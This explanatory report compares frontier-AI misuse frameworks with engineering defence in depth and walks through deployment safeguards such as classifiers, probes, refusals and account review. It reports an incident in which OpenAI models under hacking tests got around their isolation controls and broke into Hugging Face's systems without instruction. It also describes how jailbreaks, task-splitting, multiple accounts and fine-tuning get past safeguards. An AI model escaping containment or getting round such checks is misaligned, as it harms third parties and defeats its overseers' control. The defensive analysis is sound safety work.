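# Safeguards Against Misuse at Deployment: National Frontier AI Frameworks Compared with Defence in Depth

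## Misuse, deployment and the documents that govern them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. It can draft a contract, find a bug in a program and explain how a virus enters a cell. Most people who ask for these things have ordinary reasons, but a few want to do harm. Since 2023, governments, research institutes and AI companies have published frameworks on how developers should guard against this misuse, both before release and while the public is using the model. Several describe the protections as layers, a term from nuclear, chemical and security engineering.

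### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model by a person to cause harm. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers only misuse and leaves accidents to other documents. Accidents are unintended harms that occur when a model gets something wrong or a user trusts it too much. Loss of control can also occur without a malicious user. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, uses the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

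Examples from biology show how misuse, accidents and loss of control differ. A person with little laboratory training who uses a model to help produce a dangerous pathogen is misusing it. A technician who follows the model's mistaken advice on handling a sample and infects a colleague has had an accident. If an AI agent running an automated laboratory continued an experiment that its operators had forbidden, and they could not stop it, they would have lost control. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices produce dangerous pathogens. It is uncertain how much help a novice would actually get. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which one OpenAI model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, but they also report that some experts think equipment, regulated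 materials and difficult procedures still stand in a novice's way.

Misuse has already occurred in cyber security. In November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. If a coding assistant leaves a security hole in a company's software, that is an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its own models' hacking ability, with safeguards reduced for the purpose, when the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target it, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. No malicious user was behind the episode, but it falls short of the full definition of loss of control because it ended.

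A safeguard against misuse has to work against a person who can respond to it by rephrasing a refused request or taking it to another model. It also has to separate good purposes from bad ones when the requests may look identical, since finding a flaw in a program is the first step in both repairing and attacking it. NIST points out that serious harm usually requires a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them, so the risk also depends on the attacker's motives and resources and on society's defences.

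### The stages of a model's life

A developer begins by collecting and cleaning training data, and can remove material that would teach dangerous skills. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns from that data by adjusting its weights, the numerical parameters that determine what it produces. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, including by teaching it to refuse harmful requests. Next, the developer builds the model into a system such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. After release, the developer can watch for abuse and make changes, and may eventually withdraw the model or roll it back to an earlier version.

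Repeating pre-training is slow and very expensive, so a developer that discovers a weakness after release will usually try to fix it at a stage after pre-training. A copy of the weights includes any protection trained into them, but not the filters that an operator runs around the model.

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sorts current practice in a similar way. Data filtering and post-training act on the model, while monitoring and access control act at deployment, when the developer makes the model available or people are using it. Evaluations before release belong to governance because they inform whether to release the model and on what conditions.

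Some users can get past refusal training with a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help it was trained to refuse. A universal jailbreak works for most questions in a domain, so an attacker who has found one does not need a new jailbreak for each question. The best-known models resist most older jailbreaks, but people keep finding new ones. Bengio and colleagues describe a single crowd-sourced effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

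### Ways of releasing a model

How much of this a developer can correct afterwards depends largely on how it releases the model.

| Way of release | Who can use the model | Can the developer see and block requests? | Can the developer change or withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house use | The developer's own staff | Yes, if it logs their use | Yes |
| Access for vetted users | People or organisations the developer has approved | Yes, subject to the terms of access | Yes, for one user or for all |
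| Hosted service or programming interface | Customers, often the general public | Yes | Yes, for everyone at once |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | No, once the model runs elsewhere | No; it can only offer a new version |

In-house use gives the developer the most control over a model, but employees can still misuse it. For models that pose severe enough risk, NIST suggests logging how staff use them and requiring several people to be present for access. Outsiders also know least about in-house use, since a company need not tell anyone what it runs internally.

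Under vetted access, a developer checks who users are, and often why they want the model, before giving them capabilities that it withholds from the public. Network defenders are an obvious group to admit early. A developer can also expand access in stages, which NIST recommends considering as a way to learn about a model's effects while the developer can still change its plans.

The developer or a partner cloud provider controls the computers that run a hosted service. Customers' software sends requests and receives answers through a programming interface, or API, and the model's weights never leave the host. The developer can therefore screen requests, suspend accounts and repair a safeguard for all customers at once. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, which means training it further on their own examples. This reduces the developer's control, because further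 training can make a model refuse less often.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, then run it privately, study it, adapt it to a minority language or strip out its refusals without the developer knowing. Hosting platforms can remove copies, which deters casual abusers, but nobody can recall the copies people have already made. Bengio and colleagues estimated at the end of 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. Benchmarks of general skill cannot establish whether that gap also holds for dangerous abilities. If it does, the controls on a hosted model give society some months to prepare before comparable abilities circulate without those controls.

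Theft of the weights would have the same effect without the developer choosing it. NIST separates unauthorised use, in which a customer abuses access that the developer granted, from unauthorised access, in which an intruder steals the weights or breaks in to use the model. Jailbreaking is a form of unauthorised use. The distinction matters because a content filter does nothing to stop someone who has stolen the weights.

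### Risk before and after safeguards

NIST defines risk as a composite of the probability that a harm occurs and its magnitude. The simplest composite is the product of the two:

$$
\text{risk} = \text{probability} \times \text{severity}
$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain kind of attack would injure 1,000 people and has a 1% chance of happening in any year. The expected harm is 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 injuries a year. A new model with no safeguards would raise the chance to 3%, and the expected harm to 30. The model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds, is 20 injuries a year. If the developer adds safeguards that lower the chance to 1.5%, the total expected harm falls to 15 injuries a year, made up of the 10 expected without the model and 5 that the model adds. Those 5 are its residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with all mitigations in place.

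A careful developer will treat 5 as an estimate. If it is willing to accept an added 8, the remaining 3 form a margin of safety for errors in the estimate and for attackers who find new methods after release.

Measured marginal risk depends on the baseline. If four such models are released in succession, each adding 5 to expected harm, a developer that counts all earlier models as part of the existing situation will report a marginal risk of 5 every time. Yet expected harm will rise from 10 to 30, the same level that a single unprotected release would have produced. Bengio and colleagues warn of this kind of accumulation, but existing guidance differs on how to handle it. NIST advises developers to account for the tools already available to an attacker, including existing models. OpenAI's policy is to measure help to novices in biology and chemistry against the tools available in 2021, according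 to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an American organisation that evaluates frontier models. A fixed baseline like this captures the accumulated increase, but it is less useful for measuring the difference one further release would make, which a developer wants to know when deciding on that release.

Nobody has comparably good figures for biological or cyber misuse. Company frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk, unlike practice in aviation or nuclear power. Most rely instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger mitigations. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR examined, one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A company can apply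 stronger protections without confirming that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had crossed one.

A model's capabilities are easier to test than its risk, but they are only one part of that risk. Two equally capable models fall on the same side of a capability threshold even if one is available only through a monitored interface and anyone can download the other.

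### The documents and their legal force

The documents differ in the consequences for a developer that leaves out a protection. Voluntary national guidance describes what a government considers good practice, and there is no penalty for ignoring it.

- **United States:** NIST issued its misuse guidance as a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in a policy tracker, lists the close of public comments on the second draft, on 15 March 2025, as the latest step.
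- **Britain:** The government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, a voluntary catalogue of safety practices, in October 2023.
- **China:** The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* of September 2025 is non-binding guidance on categories of risk and the countermeasures to them.

Binding law creates duties that an authority can enforce. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Providers of models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In the United States, California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework.

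The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the AI Act's binding requirements. Companies that don't sign must still meet those requirements, but they may demonstrate compliance by other means. More than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025.

State-backed research institutes have also written frameworks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the safety organisation Concordia AI released the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. The framework has no legal force, but the laboratory's state support gives it weight.

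The last group is company policies. The first appeared in September 2023. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve published policies in December 2025, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. All twelve describe mitigations at deployment, but only nine set capability thresholds. These policies began as promises that companies could rewrite at will. California's law now requires the developers it covers to follow the policies they write, though it leaves much of the content, including the thresholds, up to them.

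A document's legal force determines whether a developer must put protections in place, but not how well they work together. In engineering, defence in depth means placing successive layers between a hazard and a harm, so that no single failure leads to the harm. A model that refuses, a filter that screens its answers and a team that closes abusive accounts look like three such layers, but if one jailbreak gets past all of them, the developer has less protection than the number of layers suggests. The question for the American, Chinese, British and European documents is whether the layers they describe provide defence in depth in this sense.

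## What engineers mean by defence in depth

The term comes from trench warfare. During the First World War, the French and German armies replaced a single front line with a deep system of connected trenches and strong points, so that an enemy who broke through the front had more to cross behind it. *Defense in Depth*, a short history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the nuclear use of the phrase to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. An army defends against an opponent who searches for gaps, whereas most threats to a reactor, such as a corroded pipe or a misread dial, are unintentional.

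Engineers have not always used the phrase consistently, as Drouin, Wagner and colleagues found in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (2016), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's online definition, *Defense in depth*, calls for several independent and redundant layers and rules out relying exclusively on any one of them, however robust. Engineers who trust one layer must therefore still build others, because they may be wrong about it. Elsewhere the NRC says the purpose is to compensate for uncertainty, including uncertainty from limited operating experience with a new technology. Even an accident that designers anticipated can take a course they did not predict, the commission added in a blog post (NRC, 2016).

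### Five levels in a nuclear plant

*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report known as INSAG-10, defines the idea more exactly by distinguishing barriers from levels of defence. Barriers physically separate radioactive material from the public. A water-cooled reactor typically has four: the solid fuel itself, the metal cladding around it, the sealed cooling circuit and the containment building. Levels of defence are the equipment and procedures that keep those barriers intact and protect people if the barriers fail.

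| Level | Objective | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Conservative design; high quality in construction and operation |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control and protection systems; surveillance |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Engineered safety features; accident procedures |
| 4 | Control severe conditions and limit their consequences | Additional measures and accident management |
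| 5 | Limit the harm from a significant release of radioactive material | Emergency response off site |

In a nuclear plant, sound materials, generous margins and inspection make a crack unlikely in a pipe that carries cooling water to the core. If a crack forms anyway, instruments detect the change and control systems bring the plant back to normal operation. If the pipe breaks, safety systems shut the reactor down and keep the core cool. If those fail too, staff use whatever the plant has left, including any source of fresh water, to cool the core and protect the containment. If radioactive material still escapes, the authorities shelter or evacuate people nearby and restrict local food.

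Early plants generally had only the first three levels. Engineers added the last two after studying severe accidents, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The scheme remains in use. In 2024 the IAEA issued an addendum for small reactors, *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety*, and in *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* it updated its method for checking how completely a plant covers the five levels.

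The IAEA expects a plant to have all five levels and to prevent a failure at one, or even a combination of failures at several, from spreading to the levels behind. It calls independence between the levels a key part of achieving this. An operator may not keep a plant running without one element of the defence just because the others remain, and good accident management does not excuse poor design. Prevention comes first because a plant becomes less predictable once it leaves the conditions its operators know well.

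Independence is difficult to achieve in equipment. Engineers use redundancy, which means installing more pumps, for example, than a plant needs, but identical pumps may share a design fault. Diversity, which means using equipment that does the same job in a different way, protects against that. A fire can still destroy two different machines in the same room, so the agency also wants redundant safety systems kept physically apart. Where independent levels are impossible, as with the sudden failure of the vessel that holds the core, the agency relies on careful choice of materials, periodic inspection and extra margins.

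Dividing protection among independent layers also makes its reliability easier to measure. To show that a single layer fails only once in a million demands, an engineer would need millions of trials. Three independent layers that each fail once in a hundred would give the same overall figure, and several hundred trials of each would show roughly how often it fails. The IAEA argues similarly that in a reactor with several independent layers, each component needs only moderate reliability, and operating records can supply its failure rate. In 1996 the agency thought that future plants could bring the chance of severe core damage below one in 100,000 a year, but that a much smaller figure would be hard to validate. It also named matters that probabilities capture badly, including software reliability, some human errors and an organisation's safety culture.

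### Layer of protection analysis

Chemical engineers have a simpler method for deciding whether a plant has enough layers against a particular accident. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, dates layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, to the 1990s, when a safety centre of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers developed it with companies including Dow. The analyst first estimates how often an initiating event occurs, such as a valve sticking open. Each layer then has a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when the plant needs it. Multiplying these figures gives the frequency of the harm:

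$$
f_{\text{harm}} = f_{\text{event}} \times P_1 \times P_2 \times \dots \times P_n
$$

Suppose a valve sticks once every 10 years on average, or 0.1 times a year. An operator responding to an alarm fails to stop the accident 1 time in 10, an automatic cut-off fails 1 time in 10, and a pressure relief valve fails 1 time in 100. The accident then has a frequency of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.00001 a year, which is once in 100,000 years. The analyst compares this with a target the company set in advance. If the frequency is too high, the company must add a layer or improve an existing one.

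This multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. If the alarm and the cut-off share a sensor, a dead sensor disables both, and the simplest rule is to count them as one layer. The result then rises to 0.0001 a year, ten times the first answer, although the plant's equipment is the same.

In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, and the resulting cloud of vapour exploded. After the accident, British regulators, companies and trade unions wrote down what qualifies as a layer. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive published in 2009, requires a protection layer to be effective, independent and auditable.

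To be effective, a layer must detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time to bring it under control. An alarm that warns of a high fuel level is only part of a layer, which also includes the operator who hears it, the valve the operator closes and enough time to close it. To be independent, a layer must share nothing essential with another layer or with the event that started the trouble. To be auditable, it must be possible to check that the layer still works as designed. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers has a longer list of seven core attributes, which includes access security and management of change. In practice, access security means controlling who can alter or switch off a layer, and management of change means reviewing the layer's performance whenever the plant around it changes.

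Chambers, who works for the British regulator, applies the method to a tank like those at Buncefield, using figures typical of the studies that companies submit. Staff fill the tank 50 times a year and line up the wrong valves once in 200 attempts, so this mistake occurs 0.25 times a year. The tank has three safeguards, which are an alarm that an operator responds to, a check by a second operator and an automatic cut-off. Each fails one time in ten when needed.

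A stuck level gauge happens about 0.014 times a year during filling, 18 times less often than the valve mistake. But the alarm uses that same gauge, so Chambers does not count the alarm as protection in this case. The stuck gauge therefore still contributes more than half as much to the estimated frequency of an explosion as the valve mistake does.

A set of layers can look adequate against each route to a harm and still be inadequate against all the routes together, because their frequencies add up. In the same example, five initiating events can lead to the explosion. An analyst who looked only at the worst of them would conclude that the site needed one more layer that failed no more than once in 60 demands. When all five are included, that layer can fail no more than about once in 220 demands.

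Engineers disagree about how strictly to treat shared parts. *Dependent, Independent and Pseudo-Independent Protection Layers in Risk Analysis* (2015) states the usual assumption that a dependent layer gets no credit. The British guidance also permits a more detailed analysis that requires only "sufficient" independence, if the analyst studies how each shared component can fail. This avoids leaving out a layer that may be useful, but it depends on the analyst finding every connection, and some are easy to miss. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) describes layers that have separate components but use the same supply of compressed air, electricity or cooling water.

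### The Swiss cheese model

A probability of failure on demand does not explain why a layer fails. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), an article for doctors, compares defensive layers with slices of Swiss cheese. Each layer has holes, but unlike those in cheese, they open, close and move. Harm usually follows only when holes in many layers line up for a moment. The picture grew directly out of nuclear engineering. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) recounts how the engineer John Wreathall sketched overlapping planes in 1987 and James Reason, a British psychologist, added the holes.

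Reason gives two causes for the holes. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, and their effect is usually brief. At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators broke plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and writers of procedures, and may lie dormant for years. Some make mistakes more likely, as understaffing does. Others leave lasting weaknesses, such as an alarm that nobody trusts. At an AI company, an employee who wrongly restored a banned account would commit an active failure, while a decision months earlier to test a content filter only in English would be a latent condition. Specific mistakes are hard to foresee, but people can look for latent conditions and fix them before an accident.

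The picture explains less than its popularity suggests. It gives no probabilities, and Reason himself wrote that no experiment could refute it and that he had never intended it as a testable scientific model. Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, objected that it assumes independent barriers whose holes line up partly by chance. Larouzee and Le Coze defend Reason by pointing to his earlier diagrams, one of which has a separate path from management decisions straight to the defences. His Chernobyl example also involves one group of people disabling several layers. Leveson's objection still applies to the simplified drawing, the version most people know. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, surveyed health professionals who were comfortable with the model and found that only 30% recognised an active error as one of the holes.

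### The flood at Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan off from the electricity grid. The three reactors then running shut down automatically and emergency diesel generators started, as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami arrived, more than twice as high as the plant's defences allowed for. Seawater flooded the basements that housed most of the generators, the switchgear that distributes their power and some of the backup batteries.

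The site had thirteen emergency generators for six reactors, and only one kept supplying power after the flood. Some of the equipment was diverse as well as redundant. Two air-cooled generators in a separate building stayed dry but could not supply power because the flood had ruined their switchgear. Three reactor cores melted over the following days.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several layers together. The number of generators was a poor guide to the plant's safety, because nearly all of them depended on the same basements staying dry. The damage also affected several levels of defence. Without power, the plant lost cooling systems meant to prevent a meltdown, and operators lost many of the instruments and lights they needed to manage the accident. Outside the plant, the earthquake and tsunami had damaged the roads and communications needed for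 an evacuation. In Reason's terms, the low estimate of the largest wave and the decision to put generators in basements were latent conditions that had existed for decades before the tsunami.

Fifteen years earlier, the IAEA had named flooding as a hazard that could start an accident and also block the means of coping with it. People can have the same effect, and the agency warned that operators' mistakes had considerable potential to trigger common-cause failures, citing Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as examples.

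Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud (2017) argue in *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* that Fukushima confirmed the merits of defence in depth. They work for EDF, the French nuclear operator, and so have an interest in that conclusion, but the facts largely support them because the plant's layers lacked the independence that the concept requires. However, if every disaster shows only that someone applied the concept badly, then knowing that a plant has defence in depth is little reassurance until someone has checked how independent its layers are.

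### Defence against an intelligent adversary

Perneger notes that the Swiss cheese model draws attention to randomness and away from deliberate action. A thief studies the defences and chooses a route through them rather than waiting for holes to line up by chance. Security engineers accordingly give defence in depth a modest aim. An industrial security standard included in Fraunhofer's *Defence in Depth*, a collection of definitions, describes layers intended to delay an attack if they cannot prevent it.

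The physical protection of nuclear material is the most developed example. It begins with a design basis threat, which describes the adversary that a site must be able to defeat, including the number of attackers, their weapons, tools and training, and whether an employee is helping them. The state or its regulator writes this description and usually keeps the details secret. American rules set one threat for sabotage and another for theft of material usable in weapons. Unlike a saboteur, a thief has to get away after reaching the target.

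A design basis threat gives engineers something definite to design and test against, much as an assumed pipe break does in reactor safety. It also has a similar weakness, since a site may fail against attackers stronger than those it describes, so the description needs revision as real adversaries acquire new skills.

Analysts can estimate how often pumps fail from the records of many pumps. They have no comparable record of attacks on nuclear stores, so they usually assume that an attack takes place and calculate the chance of stopping it. The defenders have to detect the intruders, delay them and respond before they finish. The standard measure of effectiveness is

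$$
P_E = P_I \times P_N
$$

where $P_I$ is the probability of interruption, meaning that guards confront the intruders in time, and $P_N$ is the probability of neutralisation, meaning that the guards then stop them.

In an invented example, intruders need eight minutes after reaching the fence: one to cross the yard, three to break through a wall, three to open a vault and one to remove the material. Guards arrive six minutes after an alarm. Sensors at the fence, the wall and the vault detect intruders with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. An alarm at the fence gives the guards eight minutes and one at the wall gives them seven, both of which are enough. An alarm at the vault leaves only four minutes, so the guards arrive too late to stop the theft, even though the vault sensor is the most likely to detect the intruders.

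If the fence and wall sensors fail independently, the probability that at least one raises the alarm in time is 1 − (0.5 × 0.2), or 0.9. If the guards stop the intruders in 80% of confrontations, the system's effectiveness is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If the guards took seven and a half minutes, an alarm at the wall would also come too late, and effectiveness would fall to 0.4 with every sensor and barrier unchanged. An intelligent attacker will prefer the route where the system is least effective, so analysts judge a site by its weakest path.

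This formula resembles the one for chemical plants, but its factors are probabilities of success. In LOPA, each further independent layer makes harm less likely, whereas physical protection needs detection, delay and response all to work. Excellent detection cannot make up for guards who arrive late. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* therefore concludes that fences, doors and sensors are not independent layers, since they all depend on the same response. Adding more of them provides useful redundancy within one function, but not defence in depth as nuclear safety engineers understand it.

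Misuse of a hosted AI model is more like a vault theft than a burst pipe. A monitoring team that discovers a dangerous conversation the next day can close the account, but the user already has the answer. Closing the account may still prevent the next stage of a long project, just as an alarm at the wall can prevent a theft from the vault. Someone misusing a model can often rephrase a refused request with little effort or risk, while someone breaking into a vault risks arrest or death at the first attempt. A safeguard's miss rate, the share of harmful attempts that it lets through, therefore predicts future performance less reliably than a pump's failure record does.

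### Criteria for judging a set of layers

Nuclear safety, chemical engineering and physical protection together yield six criteria that apply to any set of layers. No single engineering document lists exactly these six.

1. **Distinct functions.** Each layer does a complete job that no other layer already does. The HSE treats an evacuation siren at a fuel depot as part of the layer that detects an overflow, because the siren is useless until something detects the danger.

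2. **Independence.** Each layer works even if the others have failed, and whatever started the trouble does not disable it. This applies to people as well as equipment. If an operator forgets to stop filling a tank, an analyst may have to disregard the same operator's response to the alarm that follows.

3. **Measured performance.** Evidence supports the failure rate that an operator claims for each layer, preferably from the site where it works. Manufacturers' figures may come from ideal conditions. For most automatic protection that does not meet the relevant industry standard, the HSE allows a claim of no better than one failure in ten demands, and the operator must still justify that figure.

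4. **Periodic testing.** Staff regularly check that each layer still works, having first asked what could degrade it and how often to look. Where a layer relies on people, the tests include emergency exercises. A certificate from the day of installation is not enough.

5. **Outside inspection.** Someone other than the operator examines the case for safety. Under the IAEA scheme, the regulator makes its own technical assessment of the operator's justification and inspects the plant for defects. The agency also recommends peer review by experts from other countries.

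6. **A final layer that limits harm.** Plans exist for the case in which every preventive layer fails. The IAEA considers it inconsistent with defence in depth to dismiss emergency plans off site because the earlier levels ought to be effective. The plans must also fit the particular harm. A wall around a fuel tank can keep spilt petrol out of a river, but it does not stop a cloud of vapour from forming and exploding.

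## Measures applied when a model is deployed

Identity checks, content filters and account suspensions clearly belong to the deployment stage. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) divides this stage in two, placing filters under deployment and tools for tracking use, such as watermarks, under post-deployment monitoring. The division matters little on a hosted service, since a provider can block a request at once and examine the account behind it the next day. Refusal training, security for the weights and fine-tuning by customers are harder to assign to a stage.

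### Cases on the boundary

Refusal training belongs with the training measures, even though the refusals happen during deployment, because the mechanism is part of the model's weights. The developer has to retrain the model to change how it refuses, but can replace a filter without changing the model. This classification also prevents double counting. A framework may list refusal training among its training measures and the model's refusals among its deployment measures, but they are one layer of defence.

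Protecting the weights against theft starts during training and continues for as long as a copy exists. It does not involve judging requests, and *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, leaves organisational security to other documents. But the deployment measures cannot work without weight security, because stolen weights come without the service's filters.

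Although fine-tuning is a form of training, controls on customer fine-tuning count as deployment measures because the developer applies them to a service that people are already using. A developer can vet the customers who may fine-tune, scan their training examples for harmful material, and test the model before and after. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo refusal training, so test results for the released model may not hold for customers' fine-tuned versions. A separate filter around the model is more robust to fine-tuning than the model's own refusals, because the customer's training does not alter it.

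### One request through a hosted service

Suppose a customer asks a hosted model for a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) against software that hospitals use. The customer may be a penetration tester, whom a hospital pays to attack its systems and report the weak points, or a criminal planning to extort the hospital. Both could send exactly the same request.

A provider can first screen for potential misusers when a customer opens an account. It can check an email address, a payment card, a location and sometimes an identity document, and turn away people it has already banned. These checks take honest customers' time and require them to share personal data. They miss anyone with a clean record, a stolen account or a convincing false identity. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described in September 2026 how competitors copy models' abilities on an industrial scale,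 often through thousands of fake accounts, so ordinary account checks evidently do not keep out a well-organised group.

An input classifier then examines the prompt. A classifier is a model that labels prompts or answers as harmful or harmless, and this one can block the request before the main model starts to answer. It adds computation and some delay to every request, and it cannot determine the customer's purpose if the prompt does not reveal it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that language models used as classifiers can also miss a malicious project if the user splits it into harmless-looking steps or spreads it over several accounts.

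If the prompt reaches the model, the model may refuse it. The model can take the whole conversation into account and give a more useful response than a bare refusal, such as explaining how to repair a flaw without writing an attack that exploits it. The main weakness of refusals is that jailbreaks can get around them. Refusing takes almost no extra compute, though the training behind it can make a model too cautious about legitimate questions.

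An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. This takes more computation than checking a prompt once, and an answer that looks harmless on its own can still get past the classifier. If it does, the customer has the code, and the later steps can only prevent further requests or limit how many other people succeed.

The service also records the exchange. Staff need this log to find patterns that the classifiers missed, although logging stops nothing by itself. Logs take up storage and, more seriously, reduce customers' privacy. They don't show what the customer does with the code elsewhere, and the provider may have none for customers whose contracts rule out retention.

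Account-level review uses these records to look across many exchanges. Ten questions about one hospital's network may each be routine but together look like preparation for an attack. Review can also detect repeated attempts to get past safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers can still get past models' safeguards about half the time when they have ten tries. If the tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 7% chance. Suspending the account after three failures would then cut the attacker's overall chance to about 20%. An attacker with three accounts, however, would have nine tries and nearly the original chance. Account-level review also tends to flag penetration testers, whose ordinary work resembles an attack.

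Automated review passes the difficult cases to people. A human reviewer can weigh the context and, where the provider allows it, ask the customer for proof of a contract with the hospital. Microsoft employees, for example, review some flagged content on the company's Azure OpenAI Service. People are slower and more expensive than classifiers, and customers may not want strangers reading their work. Reviewers also depend on the earlier steps to flag the right cases.

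If the reviewer concludes that the customer is a criminal, the provider can suspend the account and, in severe cases, alert law enforcement. Suspension is easy for the provider and stops further use through that account, but it does not affect the criminal's other accounts, whether with the same provider or others. A mistaken suspension can also halt an honest company's work.

When the customer succeeded with a jailbreak that others could reuse, the provider also has to repair the safeguard for everyone. In a rapid response, engineers collect examples of the technique, generate variations, retrain the classifier and check that it has not begun to block harmless requests. The provider may have to withdraw the model in the meantime. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time, on 9 June 2026, and later that month a jailbreak led the US government to impose export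 controls. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and to Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model. The suspension stopped misuse by any technique but also cut off every lawful user. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that both models were back by 1 July, with a new classifier on Fable 5 that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies to one known technique and gives little indication of how well the classifier will block new ones.

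### Training and tuning a classifier

The quickest way to build a classifier is to instruct an ordinary language model to judge whether a text is harmful. This needs no special training, but running the model on every exchange is slow and expensive. Developers can instead train a smaller model for this task, which takes longer to build but usually costs less to run.

*Constitutional Classifiers*, which Anthropic published in 2025, describes a method for training classifiers to block harmful content. The developer writes a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content that the classifier should block and the kinds that it should allow. A language model uses the list to generate many artificial examples, and software varies them so that the classifier also learns to recognise harmful requests in unfamiliar forms. The developer adds a large pool of harmless prompts and answers to limit false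 alarms. When a new threat appears, the developer can revise the list and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks to accumulate.

A linear probe is much cheaper. While a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and a probe is a simple formula that turns these into an estimate of harm:

$$
p_t = \sigma(w \cdot a_t + b)
$$

Here $a_t$ stands for the activations at the current token, which is a word or part of one. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and the function $\sigma$ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Because the main model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on one open-weight model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier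 with four billion parameters would need about eight billion operations per token, some 20,000 times as many.

Training a probe to judge unfinished answers is difficult because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful answer may begin with several sentences of harmless background. With the simplest training method, the probe would learn to flag the background too. The Anthropic team therefore gave the most weight in training to the tokens where the probe's harm scores were highest. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a high score on one word could not block an answer.

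A probe or classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which it blocks an exchange. A lower threshold reduces the miss rate but blocks more harmless exchanges. In most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds so that each classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. At that setting, their best probe missed about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 jailbreak attempts from earlier testing. These attempts were fixed recordings, so the test does not measure how well the probe would perform against someone who adapted to it.

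Small percentages can be misleading because real attempts are rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, and 100 of them, or one in 100,000, are real attempts to obtain dangerous help. The table compares three possible thresholds. The false-alarm rates of 0.38% and 0.05% match the refusal rates Anthropic measured on real traffic for its 2025 and 2026 systems, and the other figures are invented.

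| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Harmless exchanges blocked per day | Attempts missed per day | Share of blocked exchanges that are real attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.38% | 1% | 38,000 | 1 | 0.3% |
| Middle | 0.05% | 5% | 5,000 | 5 | 1.9% |
| Loose | 0.005% | 30% | 500 | 30 | 12% |

The last column follows from

$$
\text{share} = \frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m) + (1-b)f}
$$

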